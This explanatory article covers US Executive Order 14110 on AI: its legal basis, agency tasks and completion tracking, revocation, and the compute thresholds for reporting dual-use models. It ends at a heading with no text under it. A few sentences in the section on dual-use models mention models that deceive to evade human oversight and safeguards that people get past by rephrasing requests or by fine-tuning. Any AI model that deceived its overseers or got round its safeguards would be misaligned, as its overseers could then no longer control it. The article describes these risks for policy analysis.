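# Executive Order 14110: what the 2023 US order on artificial intelligence required and how it was built

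## What was Executive Order 14110?

Executive Order 14110, titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was a directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It was the US government's broadest attempt up to then to govern AI, and it assigned tasks to most of the federal government. The Commerce Department had to collect reports from companies building the largest AI models. Other agencies had to write guidance on subjects including biological weapons, power grids, hiring, health care and the government's own software. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, so it was in force for a little under fifteen months.

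*Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, runs to 36 pages. Biden signed it almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, which introduced a mass public to AI that could write and converse, and three months after leading AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Its opening section describes AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and lists the perils as fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displaced workers, stifled competition and risks to national security. Congress had passed no general law on these dangers of AI, so the document's legal form, an executive order, matters as much as its subject.

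### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but lawyers accept the power as inherent in the office, as Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), an introduction for the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress. A valid order has the force of law. According to the Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), that force comes either from powers the Constitution gives the president directly, such as command of the military, or from powers Congress has delegated by statute. A president cannot use an order to rewrite a statute or to spend money Congress has not appropriated.

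Most of Executive Order 14110 stayed well inside these limits because Biden was telling his own departments how to use powers they already had. Section 13 made the whole order subject to existing law and available funds. It also ruled out any right enforceable in court, so nobody could sue under the order because an agency had missed a deadline or ignored a principle. The order's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, and Biden could only encourage them to act. Private companies are outside the president's chain of command, so he needed a statute to place a duty on them.

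The other limit is that an order may not last, since any president can amend or repeal a predecessor's orders. Presidents have reversed some policies repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a rule requiring federal contractors to tell their employees that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009.

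### The two statutes behind the duties on companies

The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over domestic industry for national defense. Its best-known provisions let the government require suppliers to fill its contracts first and pay companies to expand production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Section 705 of the Act also lets the president demand information from companies, a power Biden needed to make AI developers report. Congress has renewed the Act more than 50 times and has widened "national defense" to include the protection of critical infrastructure, according to *The Defense Production Act*, an overview from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office. Section 4.2 of the order cites both defense and infrastructure protection in invoking the Act.

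The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block or regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. Biden relied on an emergency that Obama had declared over malicious cyber activity in April 2015, in Executive Order 13694, instead of declaring a new one for AI. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, to report foreign customers who used it to train large AI models. Trump had already used the same emergency for record-keeping rules on cloud providers in Executive Order 13984, signed on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. Biden's order took its definitions of cloud services from Trump's order.

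### The terms the order used

The order took its definition of AI from a law Congress enacted in January 2021. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces the wording, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. The definition is broad enough to include chatbots and software that scores tenants or sorts job applications, and the order's provisions on discrimination and public benefits depend on that breadth. The security provisions concern a much smaller class of systems, and readers need four technical terms to follow them.

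A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained on a wide range of data, mostly without human labels, and can be used for many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are examples. The order's term, "dual-use foundation model", covers only large models whose abilities could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators can use it as a rough sign of how capable a model will be, and they can estimate it before training ends. The order's main threshold was 10^26 operations. The order also set a threshold for computing clusters, at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running continuously at full capacity, would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. A real training run on that cluster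 would take longer because it would use well below full capacity.

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's outputs. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it, and remove its safeguards. The order therefore treats both the theft and the free publication of weights as security questions.

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people try to make an AI system fail or do harm so they can find its flaws. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Testers may look for discriminatory answers, behavior the developers did not foresee, or ways a criminal could misuse the system.

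### Earlier documents the order built on

Biden's staff drew on three earlier federal documents. One was Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed on December 3, 2020. It set principles for civilian agencies' use of AI and required them to publish inventories of their AI uses. Biden's order kept both and created chief AI officers, who took over the duties that section 8(c) of Trump's order had assigned to agency officials.

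The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. The Blueprint set out five nonbinding principles for automated systems that affect people's lives: safety and effectiveness, protection from discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary method any organization can use to identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. It was published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance. The order required a companion to the framework for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video.

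Section 10 of the order directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, to draw on parts of the Blueprint and the Framework for required minimum practices wherever the government's own AI affects people's rights or safety. Advice that agencies had been free to ignore could therefore become mandatory, but only within the government.

### The thirteen sections and eight principles

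Section 2 sets out eight principles, lettered (a) to (h), and sections 4 to 11 each cover one, in the same order. The principles are broad aims that agencies had to follow "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The later sections contain the tasks, most with a deadline.

| Section | What it covers | Principle it carries out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The promise and the risks of AI | – |
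| 2. Policy and principles | The eight principles | – |
| 3. Definitions | 33 entries, from "agency" to "watermarking" | – |
| 4. Safety and security | Testing guidance; reports from developers and cloud providers; infrastructure and cyber defense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; AI-made content; published model weights; federal data; a memorandum on military and intelligence uses | (a) AI must be safe and secure |
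| 5. Innovation and competition | Visas, research resources, patents and copyright, small businesses, semiconductors | (b) Responsible innovation, competition and collaboration |
| 6. Workers | Studies of job losses; best practices for employers | (c) Support for American workers |
| 7. Equity and civil rights | Criminal justice, public benefits, hiring, housing and credit | (d) Equity and civil rights |
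| 8. Consumers, patients, passengers and students | Health care, transportation, education, communications | (e) Protection of people who use or buy AI products |
| 9. Privacy | Personal data that agencies buy; privacy-enhancing technology | (f) Privacy and civil liberties |
| 10. Federal use of AI | Chief AI officers, risk rules, purchasing, hiring and training | (g) Management of the government's own use |
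| 11. Leadership abroad | Work with allies, technical standards, global development | (h) Global leadership |
| 12. Implementation | A White House AI Council to coordinate the agencies | – |
| 13. General provisions | Legal limits of the order | – |

Although the order presents its principles evenly, its sections differ in length and legal weight. Section 4 takes up about eight of the 36 pages, and section 6, on workers, about one. The legal weight is even more concentrated, since the Defense Production Act and IEEPA appear only in section 4.2. Elsewhere the order could affect private conduct only indirectly, through guidance, conditions on grants and contracts, or powers that an agency already held.

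### Revocation and review

Trump revoked the order through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by the count Trump later gave in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Executive Order 14110 is the 59th entry, section 2(ggg), which gives only its number, date and title. In the opening section, Trump attacked Biden's record on diversity programs, the border, climate and regulation but did not mention AI. He also revoked Executive Order 14091, on racial equity, and Executive Order 14074, on policing, which Biden had used to support his AI provisions on civil rights. Trump left his own Executive Order 13960 in place. He did not revoke a second Biden order on AI, Executive Order 14141 on data centers and other infrastructure, until July 23, 2025, according to the notes in Counsel Stack.

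Trump gave his reasons specific to AI three days after the revocation, when he signed the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) on January 23. He described certain existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He kept the statutory definition of AI that Biden had used. In Section 5, he told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser to review everything that agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and identify any action that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind each such action, or propose to do so, and meanwhile grant every exemption the law allowed.

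This review was necessary because revoking an executive order cancels the president's instruction but not what agencies have already issued in response. Agencies no longer had to finish open tasks, but a finished document is the agency's own act and normally rests on the agency's own legal authority. How fast a new president can reverse a policy therefore depends on its form. The Congressional Research Service made this point when Trump first took office, and the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS* summarizes it. A president can revoke an executive order at once. Voluntary guidance, such as NIST's, stays available until the agency withdraws or replaces it, and a company that finds it useful may keep following it even after that. A final regulation is harder to remove because the agency must usually publish a proposal, take public comments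 and give reasons. A proposed regulation binds nobody, and the agency can simply leave it unfinished.

Trump's Executive Order 14179 was written on the assumption that policies made under Biden's order had not lapsed with it on January 20. Section 5 allows for cases in which an agency cannot finish a rescission immediately. The order also gave OMB 60 days to revise two memoranda, M-24-10 and M-24-18, which contained the rules for how agencies use and buy AI. Executive Order 14148 had separately started a review of all the national security memoranda of Biden's term, including the October 2024 memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, which section 4.8 of Biden's order had commissioned.

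The legal powers Biden used also remained in force after his order ended, because Congress had granted them by statute. In the message sending Executive Order 14148 to Congress, *House Document 119-28* (U.S. House of Representatives), Trump confirmed that the 2015 cyber emergency "remains in effect". In October 2026, he invoked the Defense Production Act to raise oil production, as Jeyaretnam reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026).

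## How did the order assign work to agencies, and how much of it was done?

Biden's staff wrote most of the order as a list of assignments. A typical one names an official, describes what that official must produce, lists others to consult and sets a deadline in days. Section 4.3(a)(ii), for example, gave the Secretary of the Treasury 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions can manage cybersecurity risks specific to AI. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, divides the text into 150 requirements and finds more than 50 federal entities responsible for at least one. The offices around the president had 25 requirements and the Commerce Department had 24. The most common subject, with 21 requirements, was hiring AI specialists into the government, and much of the other work depended on those hires.

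### Grades of command

How much an official had to do depended on the verb in the order. The strongest assignments, as printed in the Federal Register, use "shall" with a definite act. The Treasury Secretary "shall issue" a report, which meant a finished document. In section 4.2(a), "the Secretary of Commerce shall require" reports from AI developers, which meant imposing a duty on private companies. In section 4.2(d), the same official "shall propose regulations" for cloud providers. The Secretary could satisfy that instruction by publishing a proposal, even if no final rule followed.

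"Shall consider" required an official to weigh an action but not to take it. Section 5.1(b) required the Secretary of State to "consider initiating a rulemaking" about which exchange visitors must return home for two years. Section 6(b)(ii) was weaker still, because it only required agency heads to consider encouraging the use of the Labor Department's advice on AI for employers in their programs after the department published it.

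The word "encouraged" created no obligation. Biden used it mainly for independent regulatory agencies, because section 3(a) excludes them from its definition of "agency". Under section 8(a), they "are encouraged, as they deem appropriate, to consider using" all their powers to protect consumers. Under section 7.3(c), the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance on discrimination in tenant screening and housing advertisements, while the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent regulator, "is encouraged to" do so.

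Law and funding limited what agencies had to do, even where the order said "shall". Section 13(b) required agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". An official could, without disobeying the president, decline to take a step that a statute did not permit, and agencies could scale back or delay a task that Congress had not funded. The drafters repeated these limits where a task was likely to be expensive. For example, Section 4.1(b) directed the Secretary of Energy to develop a plan for AI testing tools, but to implement it only "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations". The phrase "as appropriate", which appears throughout the order, also let officials use their own judgment even where they had both the authority and the money.

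### Deadlines and linked tasks

The shortest deadline, 30 days, applied to two tasks. The Secretary of Transportation had to direct a departmental council to assess what guidance the use of AI in transportation needed. The Technology Modernization Board, which recommends federal computer upgrades for funding, had to consider giving AI projects priority. The longest deadline, 540 days, gave the National Science Foundation until April 22, 2025 to establish at least four new National AI Research Institutes, in addition to the 25 it already funded.

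Stanford HAI counted 150 requirements in the order, 108 with deadlines and 42 without. Nearly a fifth of the tasks with deadlines were due within 90 days, and 94 percent within a year. The order set deadlines for 90 percent of the requirements on safety and security, but for only half of those on workers and half of those on privacy. Stanford's researchers had found that, under earlier AI orders, agencies verifiably carried out tasks with deadlines far more often than tasks without them.

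The Stanford researchers suggested two reasons for the hurry. Agencies may already have begun much of the work, and the White House may have wanted results before a new president could revoke the order. That July, Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) similarly predicted that a Trump administration would find the order much harder to repeal once agencies had completed most of the tasks. This was only partly right, because Trump revoked the order itself in a single line and only the finished policies needed a separate review.

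Some deadlines began to run only when an agency had finished an earlier task. OMB had 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI, and its publication set off several more deadlines:

- Agencies had 60 days to appoint chief AI officers.
- OMB had 60 days to develop a way of tracking agencies' progress.
- NIST had 90 days to write tools for the required risk practices.
- OMB had 180 days to develop a means of bringing AI purchasing contracts into line.

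OMB published the guidance on March 28, 2024, the 150th day. The drafters used similar sequences for labeling AI-made content and for turning infrastructure guidelines into mandatory rules. One deadline depended on the Copyright Office, which is outside the executive departments. The director of the Patent and Trademark Office had to give the president recommendations on copyright within 270 days of the order or 180 days after the Copyright Office published a study of AI, whichever came later.

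Linking tasks let agencies build on one another's work, but it pushed the final steps, often the ones with practical force, toward the end of Biden's term or beyond it. For example, a new condition on research grants was delayed. In April 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions 180 Days Following President Biden's Landmark* (2024) announced a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, and said agencies would require grant recipients to use suppliers that screen, starting 180 days later. By October, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive* (2024) gave the starting date only as 2025.

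### The White House AI Council

Section 12 created the White House AI Council to coordinate agencies' work on AI policy, including the "timely implementation" of the order. Bruce Reed, the president's deputy chief of staff for policy, chaired it. The 28 other members named in the order, who could send deputies, included the heads of every cabinet department except Interior, the directors of OMB and the National Science Foundation, the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the president's advisers on national security, the economy and domestic policy. Reed could also invite the heads of independent regulatory agencies.

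Section 12 gave the Council no budget and no way to penalize late work. Its influence probably came from the seniority of its members and from Reed's position close to the president. Reed also had to convene a task force on hiring AI specialists and jointly oversee the drafting of the National Security Memorandum. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that the Council met about every four to six weeks (*Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements*, 2024). OMB chaired a separate council of chief AI officers, which dealt with the government's own use of AI and first met in December 2023.

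Reed convened the White House Council on January 29, 2024, the day the White House released its first progress report, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

### How many tasks there were

The order does not number its tasks as a single list, so the total depends on how a reader divides the text. Stanford's 150 is the most detailed count. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, a Congressional Research Service report (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), counted more than 100 specific actions, and GAO also counted more than 100 requirements. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported nearly 150.

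Stanford's total is high partly because its public spreadsheet, the Stanford HAI tracker, includes continuing duties with no end date, such as the general instruction in section 2 to follow the eight principles. The tracker also splits some provisions but not others. It counts reports on AI models and reports on computing clusters as two requirements, but counts three separate NIST projects in section 4.1(a)(i) as one. When the White House listed 29 finished actions in January 2024, the Stanford team matched them to 31 of its own requirements.

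### How many agencies finished on time

In January 2024, the White House announced that agencies had finished all the 90-day actions, and in April it announced the same for the 180-day actions. In July, its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that all the 270-day actions were complete. A year after the order was issued, the White House said agencies had completed every action due so far on schedule, "more than one hundred in all". Independent counts were lower or covered fewer tasks.

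| Date | White House tally | Independent count |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, January 2024 | All actions due were complete | Stanford HAI confirmed 11 of 21 as fully implemented |
| 180 days, April 2024 | All actions due were complete | Stanford HAI confirmed 49 of 69 |
| June 2024 | – | GAO rated all 13 of the tasks it selected "fully implemented" |
| 270 days, July 2024 | All actions due were complete | None by Stanford HAI, which last updated its tracker on June 18 |
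| One year, October 2024 | All actions due were complete, more than 100 in total | None by Stanford HAI |

The Stanford figures come from Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. According to its *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), the researchers marked a task "implemented" only if they found public evidence of full completion other than the White House's own fact sheet, so agencies did not necessarily miss the other deadlines. At 90 days, the researchers judged another eight of the 21 tasks to be in progress and could not verify two. The success rate was therefore 52 percent counting only full completion, or 90 percent including visible progress.

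The researchers could not verify the 30-day assignment on transportation, for which they found no specific evidence beyond the fact sheet. Some secrecy was reasonable for the assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure that agencies sent to the Department of Homeland Security, since publishing them, or even naming the agencies that were late, might have exposed weaknesses. The researchers saw no such reason for secrecy about other tasks. They still considered the reporting a clear improvement on earlier AI orders, whose implementation they had described in 2022 as weak and inconsistent.

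The White House and Stanford HAI also disagreed about when a continuing duty is complete. The White House counted the reporting requirement for AI developers as done in January 2024 because the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to demand information. Stanford HAI marked it "in progress" because the department had not disclosed which companies had to report and would have to keep collecting and evaluating their reports.

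### What "completed" meant

The White House's descriptions of some actions fell short of the order's wording. Section 4.3(b)(ii) gave the Defense Department 180 days to "complete" a pilot project using AI to find software flaws. In April 2024 the White House listed the pilot among the completed actions but said the department had "made progress" on it. It did not report findings from the pilot until July. Its July list also included guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models. Section 4.1 had asked NIST to "establish" guidelines, but these were still drafts open for public comment.

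Other tasks were complete before the public could see the results. The Commerce Department's report on models with published weights counted as finished in July, although the department had not yet released it. The attorney general's report on AI in criminal justice counted as finished once he had submitted it to the president, according to Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024). Counting both reports as finished was consistent with the order, which asked for reports to the president and did not require publication.

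GAO's finding that agencies had completed all 13 tasks it reviewed is better evidence than a White House announcement, because its auditors examined documents and interviewed officials. But the auditors chose tasks with clear deliverables from the sections on government management, hiring and implementation, so they tested none of the provisions on safety or civil rights. One of the tasks was to establish the White House AI Council, which Biden had done by signing the order. Another was to issue instructions for agencies' AI inventories. GAO gave full credit for instructions OMB had issued in early 2023, months before the order, and a draft update from March 2024.

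GAO also counted late work as fully implemented. The General Services Administration had until January 2024 to issue a framework for speeding up security approval of AI cloud services. It issued the final version on June 27, about five months late, and GAO rated the task fully implemented. The delay is the clearest recorded conflict with the White House's statement in January that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions.

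An instruction to "consider" something required very little. The Technology Modernization Board met its 30-day duty at two meetings in November 2023, where officials told GAO it "verbally considered" giving AI projects priority. That discussion led the managers of the Technology Modernization Fund to invite AI proposals in February 2024, and six agencies had applied by June. The Office of Personnel Management had to consider letting agencies hire staff for the order's work outside the usual competitive process, and in December 2023 it authorized them to do so. Either body could have completed its task by deciding not to act, so the completion totals are a poor measure of how much policy changed.

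### Tasks still open at the revocation

Some tasks were not yet due when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The National Science Foundation had launched two of the four research institutes by October 2024, with nearly six months left for the others. NIST published its plan for international work on AI standards on time in July 2024, and its report on carrying out the plan was due 180 days later, around January 22, 2025.

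## Which AI models did the order single out as a security risk?

The order required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. Section 3(k) defines these models by what they can do, while section 4.2(b) sets a number of training operations above which a developer had to report. The drafters intended this number as a stopgap, but it has outlasted the order because California and New York later put it into their own laws.

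### The definition in section 3(k)

"Dual-use" ordinarily describes technology with both civilian and military applications. The definition in the Federal Register is wider because it also covers dangers to the economy and public health. To fit it, a model must meet five conditions, four on its construction and range of uses and one on the harm it could do.

The training data must be "broad", but the order does not define the word. A few months earlier, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), a paper on how governments could regulate the most capable models, had suggested calling data broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. A large collection of web pages would qualify, but a set of weather records would not. The paper said the definition was probably still too imprecise for a regulation.

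The model must also be one that "generally uses self-supervision", which means it learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word in a text. Because of the word "generally", a model can still meet this condition if its developers add other methods, such as training on human ratings of its answers.

The model must have "at least tens of billions of parameters", the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. The drafters did not specify whether the minimum was 10 billion or 20 billion. Finally, the model must be "applicable across a wide range of contexts", which excludes specialized systems such as one that only generates music.

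The definition's main condition is that the model must show "high levels of performance" at tasks that create a "serious risk" to the country's security, its economy, or public health or safety. A model that someone could easily modify to perform at that level also meets this condition. The order introduces its three examples with "such as", so other dangers could qualify too.

One of the order's examples is a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Deciding whether a model fits this description requires comparing what an amateur could do with and without it. Anderljung and colleagues reasoned the same way about dangerous abilities in general: if instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

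Another example is a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. Defenders need much the same ability, so a model good enough for the Defense Department's pilot project on software flaws might well have met the definition. A developer's good intentions made no difference, because the definition was based on what the model could do.

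The remaining example is a model that permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The danger can come from the model's own behavior, without any criminal or hostile state behind it. An ordinary malfunction that makes a model ignore an instruction would not fit the example, because it involves no deception or obfuscation.

### Why safeguards did not take a model out of the definition

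Under the last sentence of section 3(k), a model still meets the definition if its developer gives it to users with safeguards against the dangerous uses. A model that could help an amateur culture a pathogen would therefore have qualified even if its safeguards blocked every request for that help.

The drafters gave no reason for this sentence, but the practical case for it is strong. Safeguards often leave the underlying ability in place, and anyone who has the model's weights can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, a short additional round of training. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of ways to enforce limits on computing power. Users have also bypassed safeguards by rephrasing their requests. If safeguards had exempted a model, almost any commercial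 developer could have claimed the exemption, and the government would then have received no test results to help it judge whether the safeguards worked.

### The numbers in section 4.2(b)

A definition based on abilities is hard to apply before a model exists, but the order required companies to report training that was under way or planned. Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out that nobody had a rigorous method for predicting whether a planned model would have dangerous abilities. The definition also used words such as "easily", "high" and "serious", which left developers to judge their own models.

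Section 4.2(b) therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would make a model reportable, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, reporting was compulsory for two groups of models:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
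- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 such operations

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule but never made it final, so the interim numbers lasted until the revocation.

The order applied these numbers separately from the conditions in section 3(k). As a result, it counted "any model" above them, even a harmless one, and for the time being left out dangerous models below them.

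Integer operations use whole numbers, and floating-point operations use numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. By including both, the drafters made sure that a developer could not avoid the rule by switching from one to the other. They did not adjust for precision, so operations on shorter, less precise numbers counted in full, even though chips can perform them faster.

### Working out a model's training compute

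Engineers estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. To make its prediction for each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule applies only to those.

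Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the company released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the development of AI, gives the same figure and rates it as a high-precision estimate. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the largest models whose weights anyone could download, and it easily met the size condition in section 3(k). But its training compute was 38 percent of the threshold, so it was not reportable under the interim numbers. Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

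For smaller models, the gap between the two tests was much wider. A model with 20 billion parameters, arguably large enough for section 3(k), would have needed more than 800 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, over fifty times as many tokens as Meta used. In practice, the interim test applied only to developers training very large models on very large amounts of data.

### The lower threshold for biological models

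The threshold for models trained on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower. This data records the order of the letters in DNA and RNA and of the amino acids in proteins. A model trained on it can learn to predict what a protein does or to propose new ones, which helps in designing medicines but could also help someone design a toxin or alter a virus. These models are usually far smaller than the leading language models, so a threshold of 10^26 would not have covered any of them.

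A threshold of 10^23 operations would have been too low for AI models in general. Epoch AI counted 11 models above it in 2020 and 81 by 2024, most of them language models with no special connection to biology.

At least one biological model had already passed the biological threshold of 10^23 operations when Biden signed the order. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10^23 operations by the same rule. In June 2024, the American company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters, and put its training compute at about 10^24 operations. No publicly known model had yet reached the general threshold.

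The lower threshold covers models that do not clearly meet the definition in section 3(k). A model trained only on protein sequences has hardly learned from "broad data", and it is of little use outside biology. Under the definition alone, its developer could have argued that it was not a foundation model at all. Section 4.2(b) prevented that argument by basing the reporting requirement on numerical thresholds.

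### Where 10^26 came from

The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. The same figure appears in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023, less than four months before Biden signed the order. In an appendix on legal definitions, they described "one simple approach" of presuming that any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of computing could have dangerous abilities. They gave 10^26 operations as an example but did not derive it from any measurement of risk, and they did not definitely recommend any of the options they listed.

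The drafters may have chosen 10^26 without taking it from the paper, because it was an obvious round figure for anyone who wanted a threshold just above the existing models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the best-known large model of 2023, so the threshold was nearly five times as high. Anderljung and colleagues believed that no general model then available had sufficiently dangerous abilities, and the threshold was consistent with that belief because it exempted existing models and applied to their successors.

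In Epoch AI's data, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, the month after the order was revoked. The threshold could still have had an effect before then because companies had to report planned and ongoing training.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a threshold should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Regulators should then rely on evaluations of a model's abilities and risks to decide what precautions it needs. Training compute suits the first step because it is an early, rough guide to a model's abilities, and defenders of compute thresholds do not claim that computing power is dangerous in itself.

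Anderljung and colleagues also argued that a threshold based on computing power is fair. Computing power is expensive, so a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can also pay to comply with the rules. A university laboratory or a start-up would rarely come near the threshold.

The order used the compute threshold roughly as Heim and Koessler recommended. The developer of a model above the threshold had to send the government information, including safety test results, but did not need permission to release the model. Wrongly including a model therefore led to little more than paperwork. This matters for models such as xAI's Grok 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A license requirement based on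 compute alone would have treated Grok 4 as more dangerous than those models, while a reporting rule would only have required xAI to share its test results.

### What the filter misses

A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious problem than a harmless one above it, because the government would not hear about it. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds were likely to fail. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Hooker and describes several ways a capable model can stay below a threshold.

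One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains many of the large one's abilities with much less computing. If the large model was above the computing threshold, regulators would have learned about those abilities from its developer's report, but that is little help if the two developers are different companies or in different countries.

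Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by using more computing each time it runs. They can have it reason through a problem in many steps, or produce many answers and keep the best. This doesn't change the model's training compute, so the threshold set in 2023 could not reflect the improvement. Heim and Koessler's two-step approach addresses this only for models that get past the first step, because evaluators can test a reportable model with extra computing but have no reason to examine one that nobody has reported.

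The most general problem with a fixed compute threshold is that training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that models below such a threshold would become more likely to have dangerous abilities.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some far fewer. They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The figures include the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a post by backslashN on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). If Biden's interim threshold had still applied, Anthropic could have released most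 of its 2026 models without reporting them.

McCandlish said "most", so the company's strongest models may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought this likely and was more hopeful about compute-based rules. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability once took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and better methods have since made training three times as efficient. An equally capable model would still take 10^26 operations. On this view, thresholds remain useful for the most advanced abilities as long as those abilities take a lot of compute to build, but regulators have to keep adjusting them.

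### Proposals for repairing the threshold

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, even though it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'. McCandlish also argued that regulators should consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up AI research.

Anderljung and colleagues had proposed a threshold that would fall automatically, using a formula based on new models' scores on standard tests. Heim and Koessler discussed "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training method. Both ideas account for better algorithms, but they lose some of the simplicity that made a fixed number attractive. Regulators would have to agree on how much methods had improved, which is hard because companies keep their best methods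 secret.

A newer candidate measure is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that AI companies could use it to set common limits on their own progress. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Unlike training compute, loss reflects better methods as well as more computing. But it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

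The expected growth in the number of large models is a reason to raise the threshold rather than lower it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 and 165 would exceed 10^25. A government that lowers its threshold to keep up with better algorithms will have many more reports to read, but raising it to limit the workload will mean missing more capable models. A regulator could reduce this conflict by combining a low threshold with a second condition, such as the developer's revenue or the model's test results.

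### How many models exceed 10^26

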